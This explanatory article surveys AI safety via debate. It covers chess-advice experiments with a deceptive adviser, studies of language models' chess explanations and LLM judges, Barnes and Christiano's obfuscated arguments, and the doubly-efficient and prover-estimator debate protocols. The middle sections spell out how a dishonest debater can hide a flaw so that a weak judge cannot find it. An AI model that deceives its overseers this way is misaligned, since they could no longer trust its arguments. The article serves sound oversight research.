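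The reply that the reader never questioned was Black's pawn on f5 taking White's pawn on g4. D had persuaded the reader that this capture would be a mistake because White would come out ahead in material. After learning the answer, the reader followed the capture for twelve plies and still could not see why Black was winning. White really was ahead in material at that point, but D had deceptively suggested that this meant White stood better. Counting the pieces could not expose the deception, for much the same reason that an engine misjudges a position when it stops searching before the decisive event.

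C had already given the reader the relevant idea in an answer about a different move, king to h1. C said that after the same pawn capture, White could win a rook for a knight and a pawn, but Black would be slightly better because the blocked position gave White's rooks little to do and made Black's knight very strong. Something similar probably explains Black's advantage after h4, but the reader did not ask C whether it applied there.

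Willis thought that asking C about D's case for h4, or about D's defense against h3, would have revealed their disagreement. He added that which of them the reader would then have believed "is another matter". In the debate method that Irving and colleagues describe, C would have chosen which of D's claims to attack. Here the reader, the weakest of the three, chose instead and used the questions on replies that D could handle. The reader concluded that it would have taken at least two more questions to C to catch the mistake.

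Willis concluded from readers' comments on the first debate that two AI systems arguing about tactical lines would not settle anything, because so many continuations are possible. But he could not replace the lines with basic principles, because a chess position depends on its concrete lines and both sides could probably argue from principles equally well.

His second debate is an example. D argued that h4 would lead to a position in which White had an excellent knight against a bad bishop. Willis explained afterwards that h3 was winning because White could trade off Black's knight and reach endgames in which Black's bishop was bad. The bishop was bad in either case, so the principle, though sound, could not help a reader choose between h3 and h4.

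This exchange shows that a careful reviewer can ask sensible questions, get answers that hold up, and still miss the one reply that matters. It can't show how often such questioning fails, because it involved only one reader and one author, who played both advisers. A longer debate, or one in which C could interrupt, might have gone differently.

### Language models that explain chess moves

Language models often unintentionally give plausible reasons that nobody has checked, as Aphyer did on purpose. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by having six models explain 325 chess moves to an imagined club player. The study split each explanation into small factual claims, which a judge model tested with chess software. According to one explanation, a queen move to e4 centralizes the queen, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares an invasion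 along the e-file. The software confirms only the first claim, because the queen does not attack b4 and a pawn on e5 blocks the file.

Without software of their own, the models got between 10.0 percent (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 55.5 percent (Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model) of their checkable claims wrong. GPT-5.4 was wrong 22.0 percent of the time, or 9.2 percent when it could consult an engine and other chess tools before writing. The small models often put pieces on the wrong squares or proposed illegal moves. The stronger ones usually described the current board correctly, but their lines stopped matching the board after several moves. The newer models that have since replaced these may do better.

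Part of the difficulty is keeping track of the pieces, which depends on how the position is written down. Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, asked Qwen3-8B to work out the board after a move. It scored 47.4 percent when the position was given as an eight-by-eight diagram and 3.9 percent when it was given in the standard one-line notation. A model that loses track of the pieces after one move can't reliably write or check a ten-ply line. Ordinary software can track them perfectly with very little compute.

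Judging whether a move is good is harder. Hebbar and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with an engine's on 265 moves, 41 of them clearly bad. Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticized 39 moves, but only 5 of those were clearly bad. Picking 39 moves at random would have caught about 6. With tools, it caught all 41 and wrongly criticized 2 others. Hebbar and colleagues point out that this mainly shows the model could use the engine's verdict, not that it had become a better judge of chess.

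A reviewer who reads an explanation may learn which move the adviser recommends without learning whether that move is right. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) took explanations that GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote for 200 endgame puzzles and removed every direct mention of the recommended move. Given the position and the remaining text, the same model guessed the recommended move 38 to 40 percent of the time and the puzzle's correct solution only 6 to 9 percent of the time. Two other models guessed the recommended move much less often, so the explanations may have carried less information than GPT-4.1-mini's result suggests.

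Parfenova also gave a model short explanations that belonged to different puzzles. On 50 puzzles, the correct move was among the model's top three choices 42 percent of the time when it saw only the position, and 26 percent of the time after it read one of these explanations. The models in this study were fairly old and small, but the result suggests that giving a reviewer more text can make its choices worse if the text is plausible but irrelevant.

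An accurate explanation can also leave out what the player needs. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, tested descriptions by having players use them. They scored each player by an engine's estimate of the chance of winning from the final position. In one version, the opponent always made the engine's preferred reply. In a stricter version, the test program tried the opponent's three best replies at each turn and continued with the one the player handled worst.

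OpenAI's o3 model played the puzzles using descriptions that a copy of o3 had written from the engine's analysis. It scored 0.722 with the preferred replies, the best possible score, but 0.619 in the stricter test, because the descriptions covered the main line well and the alternatives less well. Thirty students who used these descriptions on the same puzzles also scored lower in the stricter test, 0.513 compared with 0.604, though still higher than with no description. Anyone who tests an explanation only by playing through its printed line will miss weak coverage of the alternatives.

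Cui and colleagues also provide some evidence on Willis's worry about principles. On a separate set of 100 puzzles, they gave o3 only accurate labels for the concepts that applied to each position, such as "fork" or "king safety". It scored 0.611 with the labels and 0.622 without them. It scored 0.851 when it received the engine's recommended moves, with answers to several replies. A weaker model gained from the labels, but far more from the moves.

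### What an engine's check covers

A model that judges explanations by reading them has the same trouble as Willis's readers. Hebbar and colleagues tried an earlier judging method, in which a language model rates an explanation as a whole with the help of reference commentary and engine analysis. They applied it to explanations that GPT-5.4 wrote without tools. The judge gave high marks for relevance to 96.9 percent of these explanations, and to the same share of those in which at least half the claims were wrong. The engine analysis did not prevent this because the judge did not test each claim against it.

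Making the judge use the tools helped. Hebbar and colleagues collected 29 claims that four experienced players had all confidently marked as wrong, and their judge missed 14 of these without tools and 6 with them. A rejection from this judge is much better evidence than an acceptance. The players agreed with it 83 to 94 percent of the time when it rejected a claim, but only 14 to 57 percent of the time, on a small sample, when it accepted one.

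Bhaskar and colleagues gave their judge more specific help in October 2026. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to grade the explanations that QUEEN, a small language model they had built, gives for its moves. With each explanation, the judge received the engine's three best lines and an automatic check of the critical line, the sequence that the explanation offers as best play for both sides. The check measures how much each move lowers the expected chance of winning. They told the judge to give the critical line particular weight because it directly expresses the conclusion of the analysis.

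The judge, Sol, also needed the help because it was a weaker player than QUEEN, the model it was grading. In test games, Sol reached a rating of about 2071 and QUEEN about 2697. In ordinary positions, QUEEN's first move avoided a serious mistake 97.1 percent of the time, but its whole line did so only 66.6 percent of the time. So in about three cases out of ten, a sound first move was followed by a serious mistake later in the line. A judge that checked only the first move would have passed all of these lines.

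The engine compares each move with the alternatives, including ones not on the page, so it can catch a line that works only because the opponent overlooks a better reply. It would have exposed adviser D at once, because the evaluation falls from +2 to −2 pawns. On the formula that Hebbar and colleagues use to convert evaluations, that lowers White's expected chance of winning from about 68 to 32 percent, a drop that the chess site Lichess counts as a blunder. The engine can still look only so far ahead, since Bhaskar and colleagues limited each search to a million positions.

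In the 97.1 and 66.6 percent figures, a move counts as a mistake only if it lowers the chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. A player could lose nine points on each of three moves, falling from 70 to 43 percent, and the line would still count as free of mistakes. The judge sees the individual drops and could notice the cumulative loss. Longer analyses also offer more to criticize. QUEEN's covered 30 plies on average and Sol's about 24, and Bhaskar and colleagues suggest this difference may have lowered QUEEN's score somewhat. A model trained on such scores might learn to show less of its reasoning.

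The check does not test the reasons given for a move. In one example, QUEEN recommends a queen move and supports it with a seven-ply line, but its explanation says a black knight on f8 is still on its starting square. Knights start on b8 and g8. Checking the seven moves would not reveal this error, so the judge has to notice it unaided. QUEEN scored 2.76 out of 5 for the accuracy of such descriptions, below all three larger models, although it played better than any of them. The exact ranking calls for some caution because Sol, the model with the highest score, was also the judge.

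Ciancarini and Pareschi distinguish whether an explanation is correct and useful from whether it reflects how the system reached its decision. An engine can help answer the first question but not the second, and it helps more with tactics than with strategy. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) includes a category of questions about long-term evaluation, in which a model must pick the engine's score for a position from several options. A model that picks the right score agrees with the engine about which side is better, but may not be able to explain why.

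The judge used by Hebbar and colleagues accepts a claimed threat if the move is legal, even if it would achieve nothing. It accepts a plan if the next step is possible in the resulting position. It marks purely strategic claims as unverifiable and leaves them out of the error rate. This is fair to the writer, because a judge should not call a claim false without evidence, but an adviser could lower its error rate by replacing specific claims with vague ones.

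Hebbar and colleagues also compare the explanations with notes by strong players, to catch those that are true but miss the point. In one position, Black's queen gives check and White's king steps aside. Black then gives up a rook with another check, which opens a diagonal and wins White's queen. One explanation correctly praised the first check and described a decisive attack on the exposed king, but left out the rook sacrifice. It passed the factual check but scored zero on the comparison. The best models covered about 58 percent of the points in the experts' notes.

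This comparison gives no credit for a sound idea that the expert left out. It also requires an expert to have already explained the position well, so it helps little with a new position, where a reviewer most needs advice. If an adviser says that a bad bishop will decide the game in a new position, an engine can estimate who is ahead. To test the adviser's reason, the reviewer could move the bishop to a better square and run the engine again. A large change in the evaluation would support that reason, although it would not show that the bishop still matters thirty moves later.

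## Debates in which nobody could find the flaw

Adviser D's case for h4 failed because of a single pawn capture, which a strong player or an engine could have shown to the reader. Debate depends on an opponent who can find such a flaw and point it out to the judge. In *Debate update* (2020), Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who had worked together on debate at OpenAI, reported a way for a liar to prevent this. The liar makes an argument that both debaters know contains an error, although neither knows where it is. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

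### Debating physics in front of novices

Two people who knew physics well debated each problem, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judges were online workers who knew little physics. To qualify, they had to answer five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debate problems would be hard for them. One problem was to work out what happens to the water level when icebergs containing different things melt. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time within ten minutes.

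In early debates, liars could dodge questions or shift the meaning of their words. One debater used "the iceberg" sometimes to mean only the ice and sometimes to mean the ice plus an air bubble. The group tightened the rules to stop this. Each debater had to list separate claims, and each round narrowed the dispute to one of them until the judge could settle it. A debater could also question a copy of the opponent that had not seen the later rounds. Since people can't be copied, a teammate could play this part.

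A debater who wanted to choose the next claim had to give up a small part of their score. Barnes explained why in an interview with Filan (2021), who hosts a podcast about AI safety research. An honest debater who knows of a mistake can keep giving up points until the debate reaches it and then win them back, while a dishonest debater whose opponent has made no mistake gives up points and gains nothing. If the judge chose the claims instead, they would only be guessing which one to examine.

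These rules assume that the honest debater knows where the mistake is. That assumption failed for a problem about a ball on a string attached to a pole. *Pop Quiz, Hotshot*, a physics blog post, sets a similar puzzle, asking how fast a ball is moving when it hits the pole it has been circling, after its string has wound around the pole. According to the follow-up, *Shoot the Hostage*, the ball is moving as fast as at the start, because nothing else takes up any of its energy, and angular momentum is a distraction.

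The wrong answer, that the ball speeds up as its string winds around the post, is tempting because a spinning skater speeds up by pulling in their arms. A physicist could refute this short argument at once, because the comparison only works if the string pulls toward the center of the post, and it actually pulls toward the edge. A dishonest debater would do better to argue for the wrong answer with dozens of claims about forces and directions at different moments, so that the physicist could no longer tell which one was false.

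In Barnes and Christiano's example, the honest debater could only doubt every part of the argument equally. One reader pointed out that someone who knew only that the conclusion was false would have given the same probabilities.

Both debaters could truthfully say that almost any step the judge checked would be correct. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong, and so that some step had to be wrong, but the dishonest debater could truthfully reply that the opponent had not identified a mistake, and the judge could not tell from these statements who was lying.

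*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) had already described misleading arguments that take so long to rebut that the judge runs out of patience. With more time, the honest debater could finish the rebuttal, but more time helps little against an obfuscated argument because the honest debater does not know what to rebut.

A draw can be enough for a dishonest debater. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments as a way to force one. Barnes told Filan that she worried about draws as much as losses, because a method that produced draws all the time would be unusable.

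### Splitting a false claim until the error is hard to find

Barnes and Christiano describe how a liar can build these arguments. The liar looks for a supporting claim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if it is wrong. The claim must be substantial enough to help the liar's case and sound like something an honest debater would say. The liar then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends each of those two claims the same way. After many repetitions, the liar either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make the wrong answer easy to support.

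Formal logic shows why the error becomes so hard to find. To defend a false claim *F*, the liar picks a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts

*A*, and *A* ⇒ *F*.

The second assertion is "if *A*, then *F*", which in logic is false only when *A* is true and *F* is false. Since *F* is false, the second assertion is false if *A* is true, and the first is false if *A* is false. Exactly one of the two is therefore false, but a debater who can't judge *A* can't tell which.

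The liar can then split any assertion *P* with the help of another uncertain statement *B*, replacing *P* with

*B* ⇒ *P*, and (*B* ⇒ *P*) ⇒ *P*.

Both parts are true if *P* is true, but if *P* is false, exactly one part is false, and *B* determines which. So however often the liar splits a false argument, it still contains exactly one false part. After ten rounds it has 1,024 parts, each equally likely to be the false one. A judge would probably find these bare formulas suspicious, so the recipe uses claims that sound relevant.

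Suppose instead that a long argument is sound and the liar is attacking it. The liar says that it contains an error that is too hard to find. The judge again sees a complicated argument, one debater who trusts it and another who says it probably contains an error. The judge can rarely tell the two cases apart by checking a step, because every step of the sound argument is correct and so is almost every step of the obfuscated one.

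### A number that nobody can factor

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes, to illustrate the problem. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors other than itself and 1. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a version in which the dishonest debater divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. If the opponent disputes an interval, the dishonest debater divides it into smaller ones and makes the same claim about each.

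The method is easier to follow with a small number such as 8,633, which is 89 × 97. When a number is the product of two smaller ones, at least one of them is no larger than its square root, so only possible factors up to 92 need checking. The liar claims that there is no factor from 2 to 31, none from 32 to 61 and none from 62 to 92. Only the last claim is false. An opponent can find the factor 89 with at most 91 divisions, and the judge can then confirm it with one.

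The same search for a factor of RSA-2048 would cover about 10³⁰⁸ numbers. A debate that halved the range in each round would reach a single number after about a thousand rounds, but an opponent who guessed which half to dispute each time would reach the factor in only about one in 10³⁰⁸ debates. Better ways to factor than trying every number exist, but RSA encryption is secure only because nobody knows an efficient one.

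Both debaters can still know that RSA-2048 has factors. If a number *n* is prime and *a* is not a multiple of it, then *a*ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. For *n* = 15 and *a* = 2, 2¹⁴ = 16,384 leaves a remainder of 4, which proves that 15 is not prime without revealing its factors, 3 and 5. The Miller–Rabin primality test builds on this idea and is fast even for very large numbers.

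The honest debater can therefore argue that the test shows RSA-2048 to be composite, and add a proof that the test is reliable. The proof consists of a lemma (an intermediate result) and an argument from it to the conclusion. The dishonest debater can reply with the same complaint the honest debater made, that one of these steps is wrong but it is impossible to say which.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would defeat debate. The proof is fairly short, and debaters who understand the mathematics can judge each lemma directly and identify any that is false. An opponent's failure to identify a false lemma is therefore good evidence that the proof is sound, whereas failure to find a factor is almost no evidence that none exists. The honest debater may be able to explain this difference to the judge. For the physics problems, Barnes and Christiano could see no such difference between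 the honest and the obfuscated arguments.

### What random checks find

If nobody knows where the flaw is, the judge can only check steps at random. When exactly one of an argument's 1,000 steps is false, a judge who checks ten of them has a 1 percent chance of finding it, and would have to check 500 to have a 50 percent chance.

Checks that find nothing wrong are also weak evidence that the argument is sound. Ten checks will find nothing wrong in a sound argument, but they are 99 percent likely to find nothing wrong in an argument with one false step. A judge who first thought the two equally likely should raise the probability that the argument is sound from 50 percent to only 50.3 percent. False alarms make the judgment harder, as they did for the organizer.

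The same difficulty arises in a debate that follows one branch of an argument at a time. If each claim rests on ten others and the argument is six levels deep, it ends in a million basic claims. If one of these is false, a debater who picks a branch at random at each level has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching it. An even chance of finding it would take about 693,000 separate attempts.

An opponent who recognizes the bad branch at every level needs only six choices to reach the false claim. One who picks the right branch 90 percent of the time at each level still reaches it in 53 percent of debates, but one who is right half the time reaches it in only 1.6 percent. Debate is efficient only if the opponent's knowledge can guide the search. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes obfuscation as the case in which the opponent can do no better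 than guess.

### Distrusting long arguments

A judge who refused to accept long arguments would stop obfuscated ones, but would also let a liar defeat any sound argument that had to be long. Barnes and Christiano drew up honest arguments for some of the physics problems, and these contained between 20 and about 30 claims even with much of the argument still missing. A judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater on a basic claim, which Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable to expect. Even at that level, 30 claims with independent errors would all be true only 74 percent of the time.

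Requiring debaters to give their real reasons would not solve this. An expert may reach a conclusion quickly using concepts and instincts that a novice lacks, then need a long argument to justify it without relying on them. Barnes and Christiano think that experts can be justifiably 90 percent confident about far more things than they could demonstrate step by step to a layperson in a reasonable time. A judge who accepted only short arguments would lose much of what the experts know.

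One reader suggested letting the honest debater argue that the opponent's case is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this was the obvious next step but worried that the debater's reasons would be hard to defend. A physicist who has worked on many similar problems might find an argument suspicious because it looks needlessly messy. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics she might wonder why someone had avoided a simpler argument from energy, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like.

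### Asking for probabilities

If debaters give a probability for each step, the honest one can be accurate without locating the flaw. When one of 1,000 steps is false and nobody knows which, the honest debater should say that each step is 99.9 percent likely to be true. But if the judge checked one step and rewarded whichever debater came closer on it, a liar who said 99.99 percent for every step would beat the honest debater 999 times out of 1,000.

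Barnes and Christiano therefore scored debaters by how strongly the result of the check favored one debater's probabilities over the other's. With a logarithmic score, the honest debater in this example loses about 0.0009 points when the step is true and gains 2.3 points when it is false. The honest debater scores higher on average, but only because of the one check in a thousand that finds the step false. An AI system would need a very large number of debates to learn from such a rare reward, and a judge's occasional mistakes could easily outweigh it.

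The probabilities must also reflect how the claims depend on each other. Suppose the honest debater knows that two claims cannot both be true but has no idea which is false. Giving each an independent 50 percent chance would imply a 25 percent chance that both are true. Barnes and Christiano's rules let the honest debater give the first claim a 50 percent chance and the second no chance if the first is true. These probabilities match what the honest debater knows, but a liar can give the same ones when attacking a sound argument, so the judge still has to find out whether any step is false.

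### Independent lines of evidence

An argument is easier to trust if its conclusion can hold despite several errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of the published studies find effective. Of 600 studies, 400 would favor the drug, and at least 100 of those would have to be wrong for it to lose its majority. If that many were wrong, a reviewer who could recognize a bad study and checked ten of the 400 at random would have about a 94 percent chance of finding at least one. If an argument instead had a single hidden flaw in 1,000 steps, ten random checks would have a 1 percent chance of finding it.

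The protection is weaker if the studies share a mistake that the reviewer cannot see, such as a faulty way of measuring recovery. Some true claims have no such support. In many proofs every step is necessary, so one error breaks the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues built a debate protocol that resists obfuscation by using probabilities and requiring arguments to be robust to such errors, but it also rejects true arguments that are not.

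Barnes has since said that the physics debaters could perhaps have built stronger honest arguments by relying more on independent evidence. Some of the failures may therefore be due to the debaters' tactics as well as the problems themselves.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge should trust a long argument only when a random search would probably expose it if it were false. This holds when the argument is small enough for the search to find a single flaw, or when it would take many flaws to make the conclusion wrong. They believe many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

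This is a much narrower hope than the original theory offered. Irving and colleagues had proved that debate could settle questions whose full arguments were far too long to write out, but their proof assumed that both debaters had unlimited computation. Barnes and Christiano think that if the honest debater's computation is limited, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater has enough computation to verify. Debate could still handle arguments too long for an unaided person, but those arguments might have to be small compared with the computation used to train the debaters. If there is enough computation to check every step, both sides can write out their whole arguments and a model trained to imitate a human judge can read them in full.

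### How common the problem may be

The experimental evidence is thin. Barnes told Filan that the group had not robustly shown that people can produce obfuscated arguments at will. They had built several examples and judged from these that a practiced debater could become good at making them. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in these examples, the answer was "not systematically". Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation arose naturally in earlier experiments, but they mean the same physics debates. The story-reading experiments by Michael and colleagues were less likely to reveal the problem, because one verified quotation can often expose a lie about a story.

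Obfuscated arguments may also be hard to construct outside a few special subjects. In a comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, one reader argues that a dishonest debater has to spread the chance of error over many parts of the argument. This is easy with factoring, but in other subjects it may often be hard, and debaters may be able to tell when it is hard. The reader's example is a model that has learned to translate a language from texts in that language alone. The model could not easily justify its translations to a judge, but if it lied about them, it would probably soon contradict itself.

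Another commenter thinks weak forms of the problem are common. Someone asked for the best solution to a problem may offer the best one found so far, knowing that a longer search would probably find a better one. In most such cases, an opponent who spends more effort can find the better solution and show it to the judge. Factoring is different because a search that has covered nearly all the possible factors may still have found nothing. Most disputed lines in chess are probably closer to the search for a best solution, since an engine that examines more positions usually finds better replies.

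## Debate protocols designed to keep the check cheap

The case for debate began in 2018, when Irving and colleagues proved that a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. Polynomial time grows like a fixed power of the question's size, such as its square, rather than exponentially. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a physical system for an exponential number of steps, as long as the description of the system stays small.

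Without debaters, the judge can decide only problems it could solve alone. If one system proposes solutions, the judge can also decide problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as sudoku. Replies, and replies to those replies, let it decide still more problems. Any PSPACE problem can become a game in which two players alternate moves and a simple rule determines the winner, so the debaters play the game and the judge applies the rule.

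Irving and colleagues use counting primes as an example. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks a half where her count is wrong. She then splits that half in the same way. After six splits, the only claim left may be that 91 is prime, which the judge can refute by dividing by 7.

The same game works for all numbers of up to a thousand binary digits. It takes about a thousand rounds, and the judge tests one number at the end. But Bob can pick the right half only if he knows how many primes it contains, and the best method for counting them that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ (3 × 10¹⁵⁰) steps. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that debaters have unlimited computation. Irving and colleagues offered it as an analogy and did not expect trained systems to solve everything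 in PSPACE.

### Halving a computation of a million steps

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) looked for rules that would let an honest debater with realistic computing power always win, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computation. They call a debate doubly efficient if the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem takes and the judge does far less.

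One of their protocols applies the halving idea to a program that both debaters have agreed on. Suppose the program runs for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 steps and Alice falsely claims that it ends in "yes". She writes down what she claims is the full contents of its memory at the midpoint, after 524,288 steps. Either the program does not reach that state from the start, or it does not reach "yes" from that state. Bob says which half is false, and Alice writes down the memory contents at the midpoint of that half. The disputed stretch shrinks to 1,024 steps after ten rounds and to a single step after twenty. The judge checks that step by applying the program's rules or, if it calls for human judgment, by asking a person one question.

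The judge must also read the memory states that Alice wrote down, so the check is cheap only if the program uses little memory.

Bob has more to do, because to find the false half he runs the program from the last undisputed state to the midpoint and compares the result with Alice's. Over twenty rounds this takes 524,288 + 262,144 + … + 1 = 1,048,575 steps, about as many as running the whole program once. If he could not run it and had to guess the false half in each round, he might reach the false step in only one debate out of 1,048,576.

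Halving the disputed computation in each round does not help a reviewer judge the claim that a pawn structure will lose in thirty moves. A chess search is a fixed program, and searching 60 plies (thirty moves by each side) would mean scoring about 4 × 10⁴⁴ positions even in the best case. A debate could narrow that search to one step in about 150 rounds, and a beginner could check the step, but no debater could run the search to find out which half was wrong.

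### Cross-examination and uncertain human judgments

Cross-examination removes the limit on memory. Alice writes out every step of the computation, Bob names one that is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step and the earlier results it uses. Cross-examination also allows questioning separate copies of a debater, as in the physics debates. With language models, no teammate has to play the copy, because an experimenter can delete the earlier messages.

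Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge must read. If the computation is a circuit of 2²⁰ logic gates with two inputs each, 23 bits are enough: 20 for the number of the gate that Bob disputes, one for the output Alice claimed for it, and two for its inputs. If judging a debate would itself take a long calculation, Alice can write out that calculation too, and Bob can point to an error in it. The number of bits the judge reads then grows only with the logarithm of the question's size, for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. The debaters again have unlimited computation, so this result limits how much the judge must read about an error but not how much computation is needed to find it.

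People disagree on questions of judgment, so in the 2023 protocol Alice states the probability that a person would answer yes at each step that needs a human judgment. Each debater then supplies a random number, and the two numbers together determine which answer the computation uses, so neither debater can control it. Bob may stop at any step and dispute the probability. The judge then asks people that question many times and compares their answers with Alice's figure.

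Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and says there is a 75 percent chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, raters examine that study, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them find one.

Small errors in many probabilities could still add up to a wrong conclusion. The theorem therefore requires a number *K* such that shifting every human probability by at most *δ* shifts the probability of the final answer by less than *Kδ*. The number of questions people must answer grows with *K*² but not with the length of the computation. For a computation of a million steps, this saves work only if *K* is far below 1,000. Even with *K* = 1, the published rules have the judge collect about 20 million answers to the disputed question. Theorists rarely try to make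 such constants small, so a practical version might need far fewer.

The theorem also treats people's answers as random draws around the right probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions.

### Arguments too long to write out

Cross-examination works only if Alice can write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may be impossible. A model may answer a question quickly using patterns it learned from a huge amount of text, but a justification that a person could follow might be as long as that text.

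A debate can be kept short by writing out only the disputed part of an argument. Suppose a model reaches its answer in 1,000 steps, each of which would take 1,000 smaller steps to justify to a person. The full justification has a million steps. In a debate, Alice, who defends the answer, can write out her 1,000 steps, let her opponent Bob choose one, and justify only that one, for a total of 2,000. But if Bob doesn't know which step is wrong, Alice can win with an obfuscated argument.

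One idea was to let Bob test whether Alice can solve the problems that her argument depends on. In the factoring example, Alice claims to know that certain ranges contain no factor of a huge number. Bob could multiply two large primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the result. If the copy claimed to know and got it wrong, Bob could prove it. To do this, Bob needs problems that look just like Alice's but whose answers he knows, and for some cryptographic puzzles nobody can make these. A reader also pointed out that the fresh copy could say "I don't know". The reply was that nobody knew how to make this protocol work, along with a promise of one with better properties.

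### Prover-estimator debate

In that protocol, which appeared in 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues shifted the job of finding the error from the opponent to the debater who makes the argument. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for each, which may depend on whether the earlier ones are true. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

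In the last round, Alice gains points if the person's answer shows that Bob was wrong in the direction she named, and loses points if he was wrong in the other direction. Larger errors count for more. In earlier rounds, the judge compares Bob's probability for a claim with the probability implied by his answers on its subclaims. If Bob gave a claim 20 percent and his later answers on the subclaims imply 90 percent, Alice gains points for having said that 20 was too low. The stakes rise every round, so Bob loses more from being clearly caught once than he gained from all his earlier lies.

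Under these rules, a debater does not benefit from obfuscation. Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. Alice can't gain much without picking the false one, which she can't identify. Guessing the direction of Bob's errors gains her nothing on average. If she splits a subclaim again the same way, Bob gives each part a 1 percent chance of being false, and after six levels the figure is one in a million. Alice now loses if nobody can find the flaw, whereas under the older rules Bob lost.

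But Bob can use the same defense against a sound proof. Suppose Alice has one with ten steps, all of them necessary. Bob gives each step an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, so the whole proof gets only a 35 percent chance of being right. His estimate for the proof is off by 65 percentage points, but Alice can show an error of only 10 points in his estimate for any single step.

### Stable and unstable arguments

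Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for the honest prover only if its argument is stable. An argument is (*ε*, *ρ*)-stable if changing the probability of every subclaim by less than *ε* changes the probability of the main claim by less than *ρε*. Their main theorem uses *ρ* = 1/2, so errors of less than *ε* in the subclaims' probabilities must change the main claim's probability by less than *ε*/2.

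Suppose a claim rests on three true subclaims, and Bob gives each a 90 percent chance whatever he assumes about the others. If the claim needs all three, like the conclusion of a three-step proof, its probability is 0.9³ = 72.9 percent. Bob's 10-point error on each subclaim leads to a 27.1-point error on the claim, which exceeds the limit of 5 points, so the argument fails the condition. If the claim needs only two of the three, as when two good results from three independent drug trials are enough, its probability is 97.2 percent. The error is then 2.8 points, so the argument passes.

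The theorem has two parts. First, if Alice has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim in it, she can earn a guaranteed minimum against any opponent. Second, if she lies, some Bob can keep her average earnings close to zero without using vastly more computation than she does, even if her argument is unstable. Therefore, if Alice chooses her best strategy knowing that Bob will adapt to it, she answers more than a share 1 − 4*ε* of questions correctly, provided suitable arguments exist for nearly all of them. If *ε* is 1 percent, that is more than 96 percent.

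An unstable argument can therefore cause a false rejection, but Alice can't reliably use one to cause false acceptances. This makes the protocol safer than the older ones, though for any particular question the protection holds only on average.

Two features of the proof limit its practical value. First, Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is about a million for ten subclaims and a trillion for twenty, so Alice must split each claim into only a few subclaims at a time. Second, the proof constructs Bob's strategy by correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth, which requires knowing the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can run this procedure, so the proof shows that a suitable strategy exists but not that training would find it.

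They also show that Alice can make an argument stable by replacing each human judgment with a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence. The safety guarantee does not depend on stability, but when Alice uses this method it does depend on the evidence being independent, because a shared mistake could make the majority wrong. The protocol does not check for independence, so someone has to know that it holds.

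### Does this solve the original problem?

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explained the protocol on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Beth Barnes, apparently the researcher who had reported obfuscated arguments in 2020, commented that she was impressed by the technical work. But she did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts.

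Her reason was that the protocol does not solve the original examples, where the difficulty was to stop obfuscated arguments without ruling out honest ones that look the same. The stability condition excludes many of those honest arguments, including any proof that needs all its steps. Jacob Pfau, another commenter, asked whether the result should still significantly change the views of people who had not seen the problem this way. Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. He added that most later experiments had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, so their failure to find any is weak evidence of how common they are.

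Barnes still hoped that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, or that someone might design a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would recognize a flawed branch if there were one. Such a protocol could accept long proofs that the stability condition excludes, as long as the debaters can judge each lemma directly.

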